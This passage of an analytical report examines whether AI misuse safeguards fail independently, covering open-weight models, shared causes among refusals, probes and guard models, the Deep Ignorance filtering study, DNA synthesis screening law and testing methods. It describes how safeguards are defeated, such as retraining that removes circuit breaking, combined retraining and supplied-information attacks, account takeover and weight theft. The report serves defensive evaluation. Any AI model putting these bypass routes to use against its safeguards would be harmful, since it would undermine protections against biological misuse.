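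Some warnings in April were stronger than the argument for buying time requires. Lambert quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert saw little public evidence of harm on that scale. A wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities, which some people called Black October, then followed, along with more reports of hacking. Lambert still largely held the original view, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry handles software.

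The October wave fits the first prediction better than the second because it came about two months after GLM-5.3. The timing is weak evidence, though, since closed models improved over the same period and a disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw first. Investigators could learn more by recording which models attackers used. If attackers often used open-weight models for attacks that hosted services refuse to help with, that would suggest the safeguards had previously prevented some attacks.

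Uren's argument is strongest for abilities that open-weight models already have. If a hosted service refuses requests that GLM-5.3 will fulfill, it can stop only people who don't know about GLM-5.3 or don't bother to switch. There may be many such people, but the service now prevents less misuse for each legitimate request it refuses than it did in April. The argument is much weaker for abilities that only the best closed models have, because people who switch to GLM-5.3 lose them. A developer could relax old restrictions as open models catch up, while keeping strict ones on new abilities. It would have reason to relax biology restrictions more slowly, since vaccines and laboratory controls can take much longer to prepare than a software update.

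## Which barriers are most likely to fail separately?

Two safeguards are most likely to fail separately when no single mistake, theft or decision could weaken both. Before running any tests, a developer can look for such shared causes by listing what each safeguard depends on.

### What AI safeguards share

Refusals and probes both depend on how the target model represents a request. If it represents a dangerous request as an ordinary one, the model may answer and the probe may miss it. A guard model built from the same starting model may make the same error.

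*Training examples.* Safeguards that learn from the same examples are likely to miss whatever those examples leave out.

Developers write a policy listing what a model should refuse, and often generate training examples from it. If they leave out a kind of harm, the model's refusals and the guard models may both miss it. Testers who take their questions from the same policy won't notice the gap either.

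Tiered access, monitoring and bans all rely on the account system to identify who is making a request. A criminal who takes over a vetted researcher's account faces looser guard models, and a reviewer sees a customer whose job explains the requests.

The same operator usually installs, updates and runs every safeguard on a hosted service, so a faulty update could disable several of them. A thief who copies the model's weights escapes every safeguard that runs on the operator's servers.

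A company that is losing business has a reason to loosen all its safeguards at once, or to cut short all their testing, because false refusals annoy customers and many safeguards take computing power.

In the table, "yes" means this kind of failure could weaken the barrier. The last column combines the operator with commercial pressure because both act through the company.

| Barrier | Underlying model | Training examples | Written policy | Account system | Developer |
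|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Probe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Guard model | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Identity checks and bans | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed rules | No | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Filtered training data | No | Sometimes | Yes | No | Mainly before training |
| Screening of DNA orders | No | No | No | No | No |

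Two barriers that share a possible cause of failure may still fail separately most of the time. There are too few records of past failures to estimate a beta factor for AI safeguards, so the table is only a guide to where overlap is likely. It suggests looking for separate failures mainly among barriers that act before the service exists and barriers that someone else runs.

### Keeping knowledge out of the model

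The earliest of these barriers is filtered training data, which is the closest equivalent to a latrine. In 2025, several large developers had mentioned filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it openly in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For all but one of the models, they filtered out most of the biology material that could help someone make a weapon.

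An AI model extracted key terms from about 24,000 documents on such biology, and software then searched every training document for those terms. The strict filter removed any document containing at least two of them, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a more lenient version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless, which lowered the share removed from that stage to 5.0%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

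A document is removed only if both the word search and the classifier flag it. This lets the classifier keep harmless biology from being removed, but it also means a dangerous document stays in if either one misses it. In a stack of safeguards on a hosted service, by contrast, any one safeguard can usually block a request.

O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that harder version, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. They did no worse than the unfiltered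 model on unrelated subjects.

The more important test was whether someone could restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models had generally failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models lasted substantially longer, and they resisted retraining better than models protected by circuit breaking, a form of extra training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful material.

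The difference was even clearer when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on harmless text from Wikipedia. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models gained none of the knowledge that filtering had kept out. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident, but would probably not undo the filtering.

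The filtered models were weak in a different way, because they could use dangerous information if the request contained it. They did well on 1,000 questions drawn from biology papers when O'Brien and colleagues supplied the abstract containing the answer. Models with circuit breaking resisted this. The two barriers are therefore complementary, since filtering withstands retraining and circuit breaking withstands supplied information. Models with both also resisted several other attacks better than models with only one.

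But no model resisted when O'Brien and colleagues combined retraining with supplied information. Even if barriers with different weak spots rarely fail together in ordinary use, they can still fail together when someone attacks both weak spots at once. A low correlation between their failures under separate attacks would not have revealed this.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the information to give the model could also read it without the model, so the model adds limited help. This argument is more convincing for the small models they tested than for a leading model, which might explain or apply a paper that its user could not follow. They also suggest that the developer of a hosted model could make use of the weakness by keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users can reach. Honest researchers would then lose less, but the protection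 would again depend on the account system.

In another failed experiment, they added deliberately false biology to a model's training data, expecting this to make the model harder to retrain. The false documents did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and they often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous-knowledge test, perhaps by familiarising the models with the subject.

The encouraging results have limits. Retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, so a patient attacker could go much further than O'Brien and colleagues did. The models were small, and a larger one may be better at working out what the filter removed. The filter's list of terms came from the same project as the test questions, so, as in the written-policy problem, one definition of danger shaped both the barrier and the check on it. The test may therefore miss a dangerous subject that the project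 overlooked.

Filtering the training data still looks the most likely of the developer's barriers to fail separately from the rest. A stolen account, a faulty update or the theft of the weights would not undo it.

### Checking orders for DNA

Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus usually needs synthetic DNA. Laboratories order it from companies that build the sequence each customer sends. These companies can compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences, and they can also check their customers. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds broad agreement in recent guidance that companies should verify every customer's identity and, if an order contains a dangerous sequence, confirm that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

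DNA companies do their own screening or hire specialist firms to do it. Many of the largest belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members voluntarily follow a common screening protocol. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by IFP, a think tank that campaigns for mandatory screening, counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA. A third are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

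A failure inside an AI company doesn't directly affect this barrier, whichever model the customer used. An attempt also requires more of the customer than a chat request does, because they have to give a name, an address and a means of payment.

### Where the law requires screening

Rules differ widely between countries. The table combines the American policy of November 2026 with the survey of other countries in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

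| Place | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Required for purchases by researchers with federal life-science funding, in full from October 2027 |
| European Union | Proposed law would cover every seller, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled over other provisions |
| China and India | No national policy, though the largest Chinese companies screen voluntarily |

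Export law adds a partial requirement to screen. According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, companies in more than 50 countries must screen to comply with export controls, but in most places regulators penalise them only for shipping dangerous material abroad without a licence.

The White House issued the American policy on 5 November. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that certified suppliers must use screening tools verified by NIST, the government's standards institute. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for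 up to five years.

Private laboratories, companies and individuals remain outside the policy. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) add that the rules for machines apply only to new ones, and that synthetic DNA is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen. NIST's part of the work also depends on money that Congress has not yet guaranteed.

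Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to private buyers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI developers can argue for this barrier but can't put it in place themselves.

Partial coverage may do little good. IFP modelled a buyer who can try several suppliers, and found that raising the share of suppliers who screen from 10% to 20% made almost no difference. Protection improved quickly only above 50% or 60%, and IFP recommends a target of 80%. These thresholds are rough because they depend on guesses about how criminals behave. The model also assumes that buyers can't tell who screens. If they can, they will go to the suppliers who don't, just as a user can switch to the AI service with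 the weakest safeguards.

American rules can affect suppliers in other countries. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that buyers in the United States account for 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide, and foreign suppliers who want to sell to federally funded laboratories will have to comply. IFP describes a German company that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

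### How outside barriers could lose their independence

Screening costs companies money that their competitors don't spend, so commercial pressure weakens this barrier too. But that pressure affects different companies at different times, and a price war between AI developers would not make a DNA supplier less careful.

Screening could share more weaknesses with AI safeguards if language models take over the checks on customers. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer, with accuracy at least as good as a human reviewer's. More suppliers should be willing to screen at the lower cost, which may matter more than keeping the barriers independent while coverage is so patchy. But a false identity that gets past an AI developer's automated check might also get past the supplier's.

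A capable model could also weaken screening by helping the customer. Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI design tools may make screening against fixed lists obsolete. If so, people who get past a developer's safeguards will be harder for DNA companies to stop than people who never had a model's help. The failures of the two barriers would then be correlated, even though the barriers share no parts. Screening tools that recognise what a sequence does, as well as what it resembles, would reduce this correlation.

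### What experts expect

The best-known attempt to quantify biological risk is a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the survey mainly asked how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and protective measures would change that likelihood. The survey paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models reached several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

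The amount by which two measures could reduce the 1.5% risk depends partly on whether they fail together. In a hypothetical example, AI safeguards prevent four fifths of the 1.2 percentage points that AI adds, and mandatory DNA screening prevents half of the total risk.

| Measures | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.5% |
| DNA screening | 0.75% |
| AI safeguards | 0.54% |
| Both, if they fail independently | 0.27% |
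| Both, if screening misses everything the safeguards miss | 0.39% |

Even if their failures overlap completely, adding screening to the safeguards helps because it also stops some people who never used AI. If the failures are independent, the risk is slightly below the original 0.3%.

The survey's figures are forecasts. Epidemics of this kind are too rare for anyone to check whether 0.3% was right, and the experts were judging models that did not yet exist, or that they thought did not yet exist.

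The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* later compared the forecasters' predictions on a related question with the results of the mid-2025 laboratory trial, in which AI gave novices little measurable help. The general forecasters predicted the outcome more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates for 2028. They also expected the risk of an outbreak to only double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, which suggests they thought other obstacles would remain.

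### Fixed rules beside AI judges

Inside the developer's own system, the best check to pair with an AI judge may be one that doesn't use AI. When no attacker was adapting to the gates, two of Yang's AI judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while one judge and a list of rules were equivalent to about two.

The list of common causes helps explain the difference, since a rule that searches for a pattern has no training data or underlying model. The rule and the judge still share the written policy, because the people who write the rules usually also decide what the judge should block. Rules are better suited to harms with a recognisable form, such as a command that deletes a database, than to requests for harmful advice, which can take almost any wording.

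### Testing a claim of independence

A developer who wants to call two safeguards independent should first run both on the same harmful inputs and count how many get past both. Each safeguard has to examine every input, including those the other blocked. Otherwise the developer can't tell which inputs both would have blocked.

The test needs many inputs. If two safeguards fail independently and each misses 10% of 1,000 inputs, the expected number of joint misses is ten, but anything from about four to seventeen would be unsurprising. If each misses 1%, the expected rate is one joint miss in 10,000 inputs, so a test with 1,000 inputs would probably find none. By a standard statistical rule, finding none is compatible with a joint miss rate of up to about 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%, which is thirty times the expected rate. The developer would need 100,000 inputs to expect even ten joint misses.

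Failing to find a correlation therefore doesn't show independence. Yang set a standard for near-independence in advance, and none of the pairs that combined rules with a judge met it, although their correlations were close to zero. All of these pairs passed a looser standard, but so did a pair of judges that clearly shared failures, and Yang rejected that standard as worthless. Any such test should include a pair that the developer knows is dependent, to check that the pair fails.

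Small decisions about record-keeping can also change the answer. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral to a human counted as a catch. The developer should decide this before the test, and count referrals only if someone will review them. The developer should also record which model answered each time, because Yang requested one version of a judge and received another in 50 of 112 batches.

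The next requirement is a control with no safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment showed the need for one, because most of the apparent overlap between their safeguards came from requests that the bare model answered readily. The same attacks get through whatever causes the overlap, but the cause strongly affects which repair the developer should choose. If the overlap comes from the target model, better refusal training may help most. If it comes from two guard models with the same training examples, the developer should replace one of them.

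Finally, skilled testers who know how the whole stack works should attack it, adapting to what they find. O'Brien and colleagues found the joint weakness of filtering and circuit breaking only because they combined two attacks that, used separately, each barrier could have helped to stop. The developer can then switch off one safeguard at a time and repeat the attack to see how much each contributes. The test should also include harmless requests, because every added layer can cause more false refusals.

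No developer can run this procedure on a guard model and a DNA company together, since the two never receive the same input. NIST's planned tests of screening tools and suppliers will measure how often they miss dangerous orders, but not whether they miss orders from people who have already got past an AI model's safeguards. The case for treating these barriers as separate is based on how they work. Without a joint test, a cautious planner can assume only that the two barriers together miss no more than the better one would alone, with both miss rates measured on people who have a capable model's help.
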